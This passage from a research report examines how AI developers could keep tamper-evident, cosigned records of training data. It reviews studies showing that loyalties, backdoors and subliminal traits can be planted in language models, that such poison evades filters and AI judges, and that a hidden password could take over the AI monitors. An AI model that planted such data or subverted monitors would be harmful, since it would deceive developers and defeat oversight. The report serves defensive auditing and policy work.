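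Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has somewhat more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, which an outside key holder would want to check. But an evaluator who sees only a selection of the data cannot tell whether the record is complete. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

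Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

There is no public sign that any of these evaluators holds a signing key or keeps its own copy of training records. Transluce's published terms mention neither. The arrangements announced so far cover only what evaluators may look at and publish, so an evaluator could find a false manifest but could not stop one from taking effect.

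The present terms would also make an evaluator's key fairly weak. METR's staff at Anthropic use company laptops, and OpenAI supplies the devices that Transluce's staff use. An evaluator who signed on such a machine would be using a device controlled by the company's administrators. The pilots at OpenAI last weeks or months, while a training log has to run for years. If an evaluator refused to sign, the company could wait for the contract to end and choose a more agreeable one. An outside key holder needs its own signing device, a long fixed term, and a say in who replaces it.

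*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends continuous assessments, public reports at least every quarter, and a narrow right of redaction that leaves editorial control with the evaluator. To protect trade secrets, it also suggests limits on what evaluators may take off site. Those limits are compatible with cosigning, because a properly made commitment reveals nothing about the data. An agreement could give evaluators an unconditional right to take the log's root off site and publish it, even if everything else needs the company's permission. This would reveal none of the company's secrets and would stop the company from quietly rewriting the record after the evaluators leave.

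Charnock and colleagues would send serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and ultimately to a government. A disputed signature could follow the same route. If the outside holder refuses to approve a manifest, the company might be allowed to proceed only after its oversight body signs an override, which would stay in the log beside the refusal. The company could still make the wrong decision, but it would have difficulty hiding the objection.

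A regulator would be harder for the company to dismiss than a contractor, because an inspector's job does not depend on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear power, banking and meat production all have official inspectors on site. But a regulator answers to a government, which could itself be the principal of a secret loyalty. An official with the only outside key might approve a secretly loyal model under orders, or delay an honest company for political reasons.

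Requiring approval from several bodies reduces both risks. The rule could require signatures from the company and any two of three outsiders, perhaps an evaluator, a regulator and a university in another country. No single outsider could then approve a manifest or block one. But each would need enough access to do its checks, so the company would have to trust three organisations with its training data. A less demanding version would have one evaluator with deep access approve the manifests, while a larger group without access cosigned the log.

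### When the signatures age

A signature is convincing only while nobody can forge it. In their December 2026 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If any of them affects signatures, ten-year-old signatures are at risk as well as new ones. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, a company cannot rule out its own unless it already uses the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

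Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that should remain hard even for a quantum computer. The simplest kind, devised by Leslie Lamport in the 1970s, needs only a hash function:

1. The signer picks 512 random numbers, arranged in 256 pairs, and publishes the hash of each one.
2. To sign a file, the signer calculates its 256-bit hash.
3. For each bit, the signer reveals one number from the matching pair: the first if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1.
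4. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published hashes.

A forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers to sign a different file, and could get them only by reversing the hash. Each such key is safe to use only once. NIST's hash-based standard joins a huge number of limited-use keys in Merkle trees, so that one short public key covers them all. Its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A log that signed its root every hour would need about 69 megabytes a year for these signatures, which is very little compared with the size of the training data.

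Another NIST scheme has smaller signatures and relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography, although the joint statement describes the new weaknesses as unrelated to them. Because AI has been finding mathematical results quickly, a long-lived record should probably have two signatures, one from each family, so a forger would have to break both.

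Older records need renewed timestamps. Suppose a company signed a manifest in 2025 with an algorithm that turns out to be weak. In January 2027, it sends a timestamping service a hash of the manifest together with its old signature and old timestamp, and the service signs the hash and the date with a post-quantum key. Someone who learns to forge the old signature in 2030 can produce a false manifest dated 2025, but cannot get a January 2027 timestamp for it. Whoever keeps the record has to renew the timestamp again before each new algorithm fails.

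Renewal shows only that the manifest existed by January 2027, which may be too late. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses months before they became public. The statement leaves open whether the weaknesses make forgery possible. If they do, either company could have backdated a manifest before anyone outside had a reason to doubt it. There is no evidence that either did, but a later auditor of either company would still have reason to prefer evidence that never depended on its signatures.

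If a newspaper printed the log's root in 2025, or five cosigners stored it, a signature forged in 2026 cannot change that record. Checking it depends only on the hash function and on those outsiders having kept an honest copy.

Hash functions can weaken too, usually in stages. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. An insider who wrote both versions in advance could have committed to one and later shown the other. Replacing a file that already existed is a much harder problem, and the attack did not make that possible. The company should therefore hash its stored files again with a newer function while the old one is still sound, and publish the new root outside the company. It could do this during the periodic re-hashing that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

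## Would an auditor recognise poisoned data in a complete record?

Suppose a company keeps an honest, unaltered record of every file that changed the model, and an auditor may read all of it. The auditor still has to notice which of several hundred thousand conversations trained a secret loyalty into the model. That is fairly easy if the conversations are openly harmful, but if they look innocent, reading them may reveal almost nothing.

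### Openly harmful data

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a politician in models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and it took hold about equally well at each size. They looked for the loyalty in both the finished models and the training data, so their experiment directly tests what a data record adds.

In the finished models, the fixed questioning techniques rarely worked even when the auditor had the politician's name. Without the name they found nothing, even when the auditor knew which kind of user triggered the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. Its scores began to separate loyal models from ordinary ones only when it knew both the name and the conditions that triggered the loyalty. Even then, people who read the transcripts saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models, but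 also in 70% of those with the smallest untrained model. Testing other politicians for comparison helped. With full knowledge, the fixed techniques drew loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor who already suspected the right politician could therefore confirm the suspicion, but would need to get the name from another source.

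Searching the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary chatbot logs, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture, and gave 100 random conversations from each mixture to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data, without mentioning loyalty or politicians.

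| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty activated in intended cases | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

In their post about the study, Lamerton and Roger argue that one true hit should be enough to set off a full investigation. The flagged conversation in the most diluted mixture gave practical guidance for political violence, and they see no innocent explanation for finding that in post-training data.

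The monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, so its precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that it flagged between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the others. If a million conversations included 250 poisoned ones and the monitor caught 40% of those, it would flag 100 poisoned conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would then read roughly 200 flagged conversations for each poisoned one. A company's own data might produce fewer false alarms, since the two in the most diluted mixture contained explicit material from public chat logs.

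### Data that looks innocent

Cloud and colleagues first showed subliminal learning, the spread of a trait through seemingly unrelated data, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A model that favours cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to favour cats too. Language models given the numbers could not identify the animal. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

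*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs in data other than numbers, including lists of names and minerals, worked reasoning and news summaries. Its strength varied widely. The news summaries passed on a liking for whales almost every time but never a liking for giraffes.

Some researchers doubt how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method most of these experiments used. According to Hu and colleagues, that paper also found that the trait disappeared when the model's system prompt differed between training and testing. But Hu and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA, so avoiding LoRA may not protect a company.

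Poisoned data can also pass a preference between models that don't share a base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used answers to everyday requests, written by a model with a hidden preference for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Models from other families acquired the preference when trained on these answers, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

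Draganov and colleagues then tried to filter out the poison. They told one AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which target to look for. No filter in their main comparison, including this judge, caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about how often such filters flag clean ones. With Reagan as the target, GPT-4.1 named him as its favourite 80% of the time after they removed a random tenth of the data, 64% after the informed judge's filtering, and 60% after another model had rewritten every answer. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers, but the samples looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

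The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, and the main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. In a dilution test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An insider using this method would therefore have to supply a large part of a dataset, which a manifest would show even if every example looked harmless. The trained models also only expressed a preference. Secretly working for somebody is a much more demanding behaviour and may not transfer as easily.

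In an inductive backdoor, a model works out both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither. Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2025 paper, which Banerjee and Aarne cite. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two datasets from that paper. A judge given a description of the attack removed every poisoned example from both, with almost no false alarms. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught all the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other. An auditor who suspects the right attack can therefore find at least some of this data, but a real auditor would not have the description given to the judge.

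Somebody can also bias a preference dataset by choosing among genuine items. Hu and colleagues studied subsets of 25,000 preference pairs, selected from about 740,000, that made five models more sycophantic or more misaligned. The pairs appear unrelated to those traits. An auditor who traced each pair to its source would find nothing wrong, since the manipulation was in the selection. The remedy is to commit to the full collection and the selection program as well as the subset, so that the auditor can rerun the selection and ask what its purpose was.

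### How little poison is enough

A monitor that finds most of the poison may still leave enough to do damage. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 250-document experiment from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, the smallest with 600 million parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

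The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batches, possibly because the model has to train on poison over several steps. This helps replay checks a little, because they have the most trouble with poison concentrated in a few steps.

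All these behaviours were simple. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied needed their full set of about 60,000 examples, whereas a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 under the same training set-up. The figure of 250 is therefore a reasonable warning about backdoors but a poor estimate of how much data a loyalty needs.

Banerjee and Aarne use the figure to show how accurate a data filter would have to be. They take 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 poisoned tokens, as enough for a backdoor. The amount an attacker must plant is then

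tokens planted = tokens needed ÷ (1 − share removed)

If the filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs

287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

The poison would be only 0.00029% of the training text for their hypothetical model, which has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in total. If a filter removed 99% of the poison, an attacker would need only 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' own count is 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the total needed without a filter from 287,000 to 420,000 and the other figures in proportion.

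The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one tested, and that the backdoor would survive all later training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. Poisoned documents often resemble each other, so a real filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The calculation also ignores false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of the clean text would remove a trillion tokens.

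The argument suits pre-training, where an outsider can scatter documents across the web and hope that some get through. 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents of 1,150 tokens each. In post-training, that would be four times the size of Lamerton and Roger's entire dataset, and whoever added it would have to explain it to the people who approve the manifest. If a filter did remove 99.9% of the poison, an insider who replaced all 8,000 example answers in the worked manifest would get about eight through.

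In post-training, the filter may perform much worse because an insider can study it first. If it catches 6% of the poison, as in the worst results for Phantom Transfer, the insider has to plant only about 6% more than without a filter. A company therefore learns little from a filter's average accuracy. It should measure accuracy on data prepared by a red team that has access to the filter.

### Asking where the data came from

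Even when an auditor can't tell from the text that a conversation is poisoned, the record still shows who submitted it and which model wrote it. This information can also make a mediocre monitor much more useful. Suppose one contributor supplied all 250 poisoned conversations in the earlier example of a million. The monitor would flag about 100 of that person's 250 conversations, or 40%, against 2% for everybody else. The reviewer could see that something is wrong with that contributor without reading 20,000 false alarms.

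An insider could split the conversations between several accounts, so the auditor should also group the flagged conversations by approver, generating model, delivery date and the machine that uploaded them. But grouping cannot help if the monitor flags poisoned data no more often than clean data, as happened with Phantom Transfer. The auditor then has to look for other oddities, such as a contributor whose deliveries suddenly doubled or a dataset that nobody had asked for.

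If the data is synthetic, the auditor can question the model that generated it. A preference that is invisible in the model's answers about spreadsheets may be obvious in its answers to direct questions about what it favours. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model that favoured Reagan unconditionally, compared with 30% for a clean model. They were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger. The model's output also depends on its prompt, so the record must include the full prompt as well as the hash of the weights. If generation is deterministic, the auditor can rerun the model and check that it produces the recorded data.

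The evidence for investigating this way is indirect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording sources and generators, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the model, but neither team tested whether investigators catch more poisoned data with such a record. The 40% in the example comes from applying a few flagged conversations to an imagined dataset.

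### Retraining without a suspect batch

A complete record lets a company repeat a run with one source removed. If a suspicious behaviour disappears, that source probably caused it. If one of eight suspect sources is responsible, the company could find it in three rounds by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. Repeating runs is expensive for pre-training but realistic for a post-training run of a few hundred steps.

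Removing a batch changes every later update, so models trained with and without it will differ in many harmless ways. The company should therefore train each version several times with different random seeds. It also has to know which behaviour to measure. For example, retraining can test a suspicion about a particular politician, but the company must already know which politician to test for.

Draganov and colleagues' clean models give some support to the idea. They were trained on different data from the poisoned models and show almost none of the fondness. The fondness survived when the informed judge removed only the examples it flagged, which suggests that a company that distrusts a source should drop everything from it. The company should also retrain any reward model that used the data and discard synthetic data written by the affected model.

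Training the existing model further on clean data would take less compute, but it is a weak substitute. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps after planting a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly, and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Ideally, an investigator could trace bad behaviour directly back to the training examples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, though they expect it to be easier than finding every kind of poisoned data.

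### Auditing earlier checkpoints

Banerjee and Aarne also propose automated tests at every checkpoint, because a behaviour that is well hidden in the finished model may have been easier to detect earlier in training. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with a fixed trigger phrase shows how this could work. The model had learned to respond to the phrase by 896 examples. At around 1,024 examples, it also gave the planted response to 21% of test inputs that did not contain the phrase. By 16,000 examples, that rate had fallen to 1%.

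An auditor could have found the backdoor in the earlier checkpoint without knowing the phrase, but would have needed luck to find it in the final model. The backdoor was this easy to find for only a short part of training, so a company that saved weights only at the end of each stage would have had no checkpoint from that period. Lamerton and Roger tracked a simple backdoor, and a loyalty that develops over 60,000 examples may not go through a similar period.

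Saved checkpoints also let auditors compare a model's internal activity before and after a training stage. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Minder and colleagues in which this comparison clearly revealed a subliminal trait. This is a good reason to keep the checkpoint from just before each stage.

### Reading old data with new tools

A company that keeps its training data can examine it again when methods improve. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer or inductive backdoors. By September 2026, Hu and colleagues had a technique that could detect subliminal learning.

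Their tool, SALVE, looks for an instruction that would explain the data. Suppose a model wrote its answers while following a hidden instruction to love cats. Hu and colleagues show that, in theory, no other instruction makes those answers as probable. SALVE therefore tries to minimise

loss(s) = average of −log p(answer | request, s)

where *s* is a candidate instruction and *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer. It first learns a string of numbers that acts like an instruction, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. Across four animals, the true instruction had an average loss of 0.410 and an empty one 0.523. SALVE's instructions averaged 0.437, and 18 out of 20 named the right animal. When a leading language model proposed instructions after seeing examples of the data, it never named the animal.

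As Hu and colleagues mixed in more harmless data, SALVE generally kept naming the animal until about the point where the mixture stopped changing a model's preferences. With the biased selections of preference data, at least one of three attempts clearly described the planted trait for almost every model. SALVE was much less reliable when the trait came from a direct change to the generating model's internal activity. A single instruction can also describe only a dataset's most noticeable effect, which is a serious limit if the data teaches a slight loyalty among a million examples of ordinary helpfulness.

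STIFLE, a method Egan and colleagues published in October 2026, depends even more on good records because it needs several datasets generated by the same model. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each dataset and measures how the weights change. Each dataset teaches different skills, but a trait of the generating model should push the weights in the same direction every time. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance.

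In an invented example, training on three datasets moves the weights by 9, 1 and 5 along the direction for coding skill, and by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 along the direction for the hidden trait. Coding has the larger average, 5 against 2, but also a much larger variance, about 10.7 against 0.0067. Dividing average by variance gives roughly 0.5 for coding and 300 for the trait.

Egan and colleagues calculated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a tenth. Removing the direction suppressed the animal preference and left the model's skill at the task intact. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for. A company could do this with stored data only if its record showed which datasets came from the same generator.

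Both tools need the data itself, because a hash can't be used to fine-tune a model. Both teams worked with small models and with datasets built to contain hidden traits. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in a single 7-billion-parameter model, and they leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as a loyalty triggered by a password, to future work.

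## What it costs, and what companies and laws require now

Tools that find hidden traits in old datasets are useful only to a company that has kept the data. Post-training data is mostly text, which costs very little to store. The larger costs are storing copies of the partly trained model and paying people to approve and review the entries. A leading developer could clearly afford to keep a good record, but might not accept the inconvenience.

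### Storage

Take a company with 10 billion tokens of post-training data. At about four bytes of text per token, that is

10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes

which would fit on a phone. Cloud providers charge roughly $20 a month to store a terabyte, so each copy would cost about 80 cents a month.

Reinforcement learning produces much more text. A run with 10,000 steps, 4,096 attempts per step and 10,000 tokens per attempt would produce transcripts totaling about 410 billion tokens, or 1.6 terabytes. Storing them would still cost only about $33 a month.

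An auditor who wants to replay a step also needs the full training state from some earlier point. In a common set-up, this takes 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight that the processors use, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. For a model with a trillion parameters,

1 trillion × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

Saving the state at each of 10,000 steps would take 140 petabytes and cost about $2.8 million a month. If each step took a minute, the storage system would have to write about 233 gigabytes per second. Storing only a 32-byte hash of each state would take 320 kilobytes, but training can't be restarted from hashes.

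The practical compromise is to keep all the data and every hash but save the full state only at intervals. With longer intervals, the auditor has to re-run more steps for each check.

| Full state saved | Storage | Monthly cost | Average steps re-run to check one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 140 petabytes | $2.8 million | 1 |
| Every 100 steps | 1.4 petabytes | $28,000 | About 50 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 140 terabytes | $2,800 | About 500 |

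An auditor who only wants to query an earlier version of the model needs its weights but not the optimiser's state. The weights alone take up two terabytes, a seventh of the full state. Since Lamerton and Roger's backdoor was easiest to find soon after the model learned it, a company could save extra copies of the weights early in each stage and whenever it adds a new dataset.

### Working time

Banerjee and Aarne call the loss of working time a productivity tax and want research into controls that developers would find less burdensome. Suppose, for example, that 200 researchers each start five post-training runs a week, and two people spend ten minutes each approving every run. The approvals take about 333 hours a week, or full-time work for about eight people. The waiting may be worse, because a researcher who needs approval from someone who has gone home can lose a day on an experiment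 that takes an hour.

Most of these runs are experiments that will never reach a customer or train another model. The company could log them all automatically and require human approval only when someone wants to use a checkpoint in an official model or give it access to the training pipeline. If that happens 20 times a week and two approvers each spend half an hour on every request, the approvals take 20 hours of staff time a week. The automatic log still has to cover every experiment, because nobody knows in advance which checkpoints will be worth keeping.

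Longer logs also take more people to review. Anthropic's reviewers already read only a tiny fraction of the agent transcripts that its monitors flag, and a training log could easily go mostly unread too. Software should do the routine comparisons, such as matching the optimiser's step count to the manifest, and send people only the mismatches. The company could also plant an occasional false manifest to test whether reviewers notice.

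AI agents may make much of this cheaper. In the Forethought note, Davidson expects them to do engineering work. They could also fill in manifests, trace a dataset's source and investigate mismatches. But they will probably start many more training runs than people do, so the total cost could rise even as the cost per run falls.

A company that waits for better agents will also have no record of the models it trains in the meantime, and those models may write data for their successors. Davidson himself says that if defenders can win only when all training data is recorded, companies may need to start building the infrastructure well before the danger arrives.

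Using agents to maintain the training record also creates a new security problem. Davidson describes an attack in which a hidden password makes a model obey whatever instructions follow it. An attacker could use the password to take over the AI monitors that might have reported the attack. The agents that maintain the record would be exposed to the same attack. A company could let agents write the recording software and investigate mismatches, but people should review the software, and ordinary programs that the agents cannot change should do the hashing and signing.

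### Trade secrets and deleted data

A company's choice of post-training data is one of its more valuable secrets. Commitments keep the contents hidden, but other details in the log can still reveal useful information. A sudden rise in entries might suggest a new model is close to release, and a list of contractors would interest competitors. The company can avoid this by publishing only the root of the log, at fixed times, whether or not anything has changed.

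The record can also help an attacker inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne advise keeping the workings of data filters confidential, but a log that described every filter in full and was open to all researchers would reveal them. Most staff need to see only a filter's version and hash, while the auditor can have the code.

Personal data is harder to handle because European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, while the write-once storage that Banerjee and Aarne recommend is designed to prevent deletion. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that another law requires the company to keep. But a company would have difficulty relying on that exception, because the AI laws and codes discussed below require companies to keep documents about their training data, not the data itself.

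A company can get around this by encrypting each conversation with a separate key before writing it to permanent storage. When it has to delete the conversation, it destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. A regulator might still object that somebody could break the encryption one day.

The commitment to each conversation also needs its own random number. Without one, somebody could guess the conversation and check the guess against the hash, so the hash itself might count as personal data. Destroying the random number along with the key prevents this check, but it also means nobody can prove that a copy found later matches the record. When a company deletes data for other reasons, such as an expired licence, it can keep the random number so that a match can still be proved.

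After a conversation is deleted, the auditor can still see that the dataset contained an item at that position, when it arrived, who supplied it and who approved it. Inclusion proofs for the other items still work because they require the deleted item's hash, not its contents. But the auditor can no longer read the conversation, search it with a better tool or replay a training step that used it.

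The last of these losses can spread surprisingly far. Suppose the 8,000 requests in the worked manifest had come from real customers, and ten customers each asked the company to delete one. The run used every request twice, once in each half, so up to 20 of its 500 steps would now be missing an input. If the company had saved the training state every 50 steps, each half would have five spans, with ten missing inputs scattered among them. The chance that a given span had none would be

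(4/5)^10 ≈ 11%

On average, the auditor could fully replay only about one of the ten spans. To avoid this, the company can re-run the affected spans before it deletes anything and save the state immediately after each affected step. The auditor then loses only the 20 affected steps. The extra states would take up 280 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, but very little space for a small one.

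An insider could also use a deletion request as cover for destroying poisoned data. Each deletion should have its own log entry that records the reason and who approved it. Someone outside the team that supplied the data should check that the request is real, and the company should run its poisoning filters on the item again before deleting it.

### What developers say they do

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality (nobody has stolen or read what they shouldn't) from integrity (nobody has secretly changed anything). They think a report on securing model weights from RAND, a US research institute, partly deals with confidentiality for AI, but they know of no equivalent framework for integrity.

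The companies' own security commitments also focus more on preventing theft of model weights than on preventing tampering with training data. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it said it would require two people to authorise access to model weights and was limiting how fast data could leave its network. That limit makes it harder to steal several terabytes of weights, but it does not stop someone from adding a few megabytes of conversations to a training folder. The standard also did not cover threats from insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights, who are the people best placed to tamper with training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, likewise sets its security levels by how hard it should be to steal a model.

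Some companies sign finished models. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025, but these signatures do not cover the training data.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe training data only in broad terms. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data generated by Anthropic. Readers cannot tell from this list which contractor wrote the examples or which model generated the synthetic data.

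A company might keep detailed logs but not disclose them, since publishing its defences could help an attacker. Public documents are therefore weak evidence of what a company does internally, but they do show what it has promised. The promises quoted here concern access to weights, theft and the origin of finished files.

Controls against the theft of model weights can still make poisoning harder. Two-person approval works as well for a training folder as it does for weights, and a register of every copy of the weights would help expose a private branch. But a company could pass a strict audit of its theft controls without keeping any record of who changed its fine-tuning data.

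### What laws and standards require

The main rules come from the EU, California and New York. Voluntary guides include NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). None of them requires a tamper-evident log of training data or a copy of the record held by an outside party.

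| Rule | Who it covers | Since when | What it asks about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025; enforced since August 2026 | Internal documentation and a public summary |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | A standard form; checks for tampering in the highest-risk models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | No data record; large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights |
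| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | January 2026 | Public documentation of the data |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | January 2027 | No specific data record; published risk frameworks |
| NIST guide | Anyone who chooses to follow it | July 2024 | Known sources and checks for poisoning |
| UK code | Anyone who chooses to follow it | January 2025 | Documented sources |

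#### The EU

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Its *Annex XI* requires providers to document the type and source of the training data, how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how many items it contains. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also describe any fine-tuning and alignment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market, so an internal model used to train its successors might need no documentation.

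The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

An auditor can learn much less from the public summary. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) write in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that it appears to offer "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". The summary is meant partly to help copyright holders, who have little need to know about one unusual file.

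The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The transparency chapter has a form with tick boxes for the sources of data, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The provider also describes on the form how it selected the data and which models generated the synthetic part, in a recommended 300 words. A company must keep each version of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market.

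The form asks for the size of the training data to two significant figures and gives 1.5 × 10^13 tokens as an example. At that size, rounding could hide up to 500 billion tokens, 50 times the whole post-training dataset in the storage example. The form also asks for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, but only "where available".

Companies that sign the chapter must protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". That would cover a corrupted disk or a careless edit, but it does not clearly cover an executive who alters a record on purpose. The chapter also does not require a log that would show such a change.

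The European Commission's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, comes closer. It counts senior management among possible insider threats, and one line in an appendix calls for companies to check training data for signs of tampering. The same appendix lists six goals for protecting unreleased weights, with measures such as a register of every device that holds them, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and encryption. It does not specify how to check the data, though comparing stored files with hashes made when they arrived would be an obvious start.

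Companies could also use the chapter's reporting rules to place part of a training record outside their control. They have to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, normally without redactions. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a company added the root of its training log to each report, the AI Office would hold a dated copy of the root that the company could not change. The log would still need cosigners because six months is a long time between copies.

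A technical standard could eventually make such a log normal practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Only a formal EU standard, not the code, would give companies a legal presumption of compliance.

#### The United States and Britain

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must include security practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This may not cover an insider who poisons the data for an approved training run, because the run is authorised and the resulting change to the weights arguably is too. The framework must also address catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models,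 which the EU's documentation rules may miss.

The state's separate training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about their data online. It applies to systems released as far back as January 2022, according to a legislative summary on CalMatters. Developers must provide a high-level summary of their datasets, which may reveal that a company used synthetic data but would not identify a suspicious batch.

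NIST's guide is more useful for post-training because it explicitly covers the data used for fine-tuning and alignment. It recommends checking that data for poisoning and tampering before use, tracking its source where known, and recording which data has no known source. That last step would be a good rule for any manifest because it shows where provenance is missing. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to go further, with voluntary frameworks for protecting AI systems throughout development. They doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary work done.

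The UK code lists data poisoning as a risk specific to AI, and the government intended the code to be the basis for a European standard. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share and keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and configuration. A log of prompt changes would have helped in the Grok incidents if someone outside xAI could have read it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their safety protocols, with records of every revision, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's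 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is small compared with the revenue of the companies the law covers.

The final RAISE Act gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to keep audit trails that help them detect cyberattacks. It could propose a similar requirement for AI training, if the act gives it that power.
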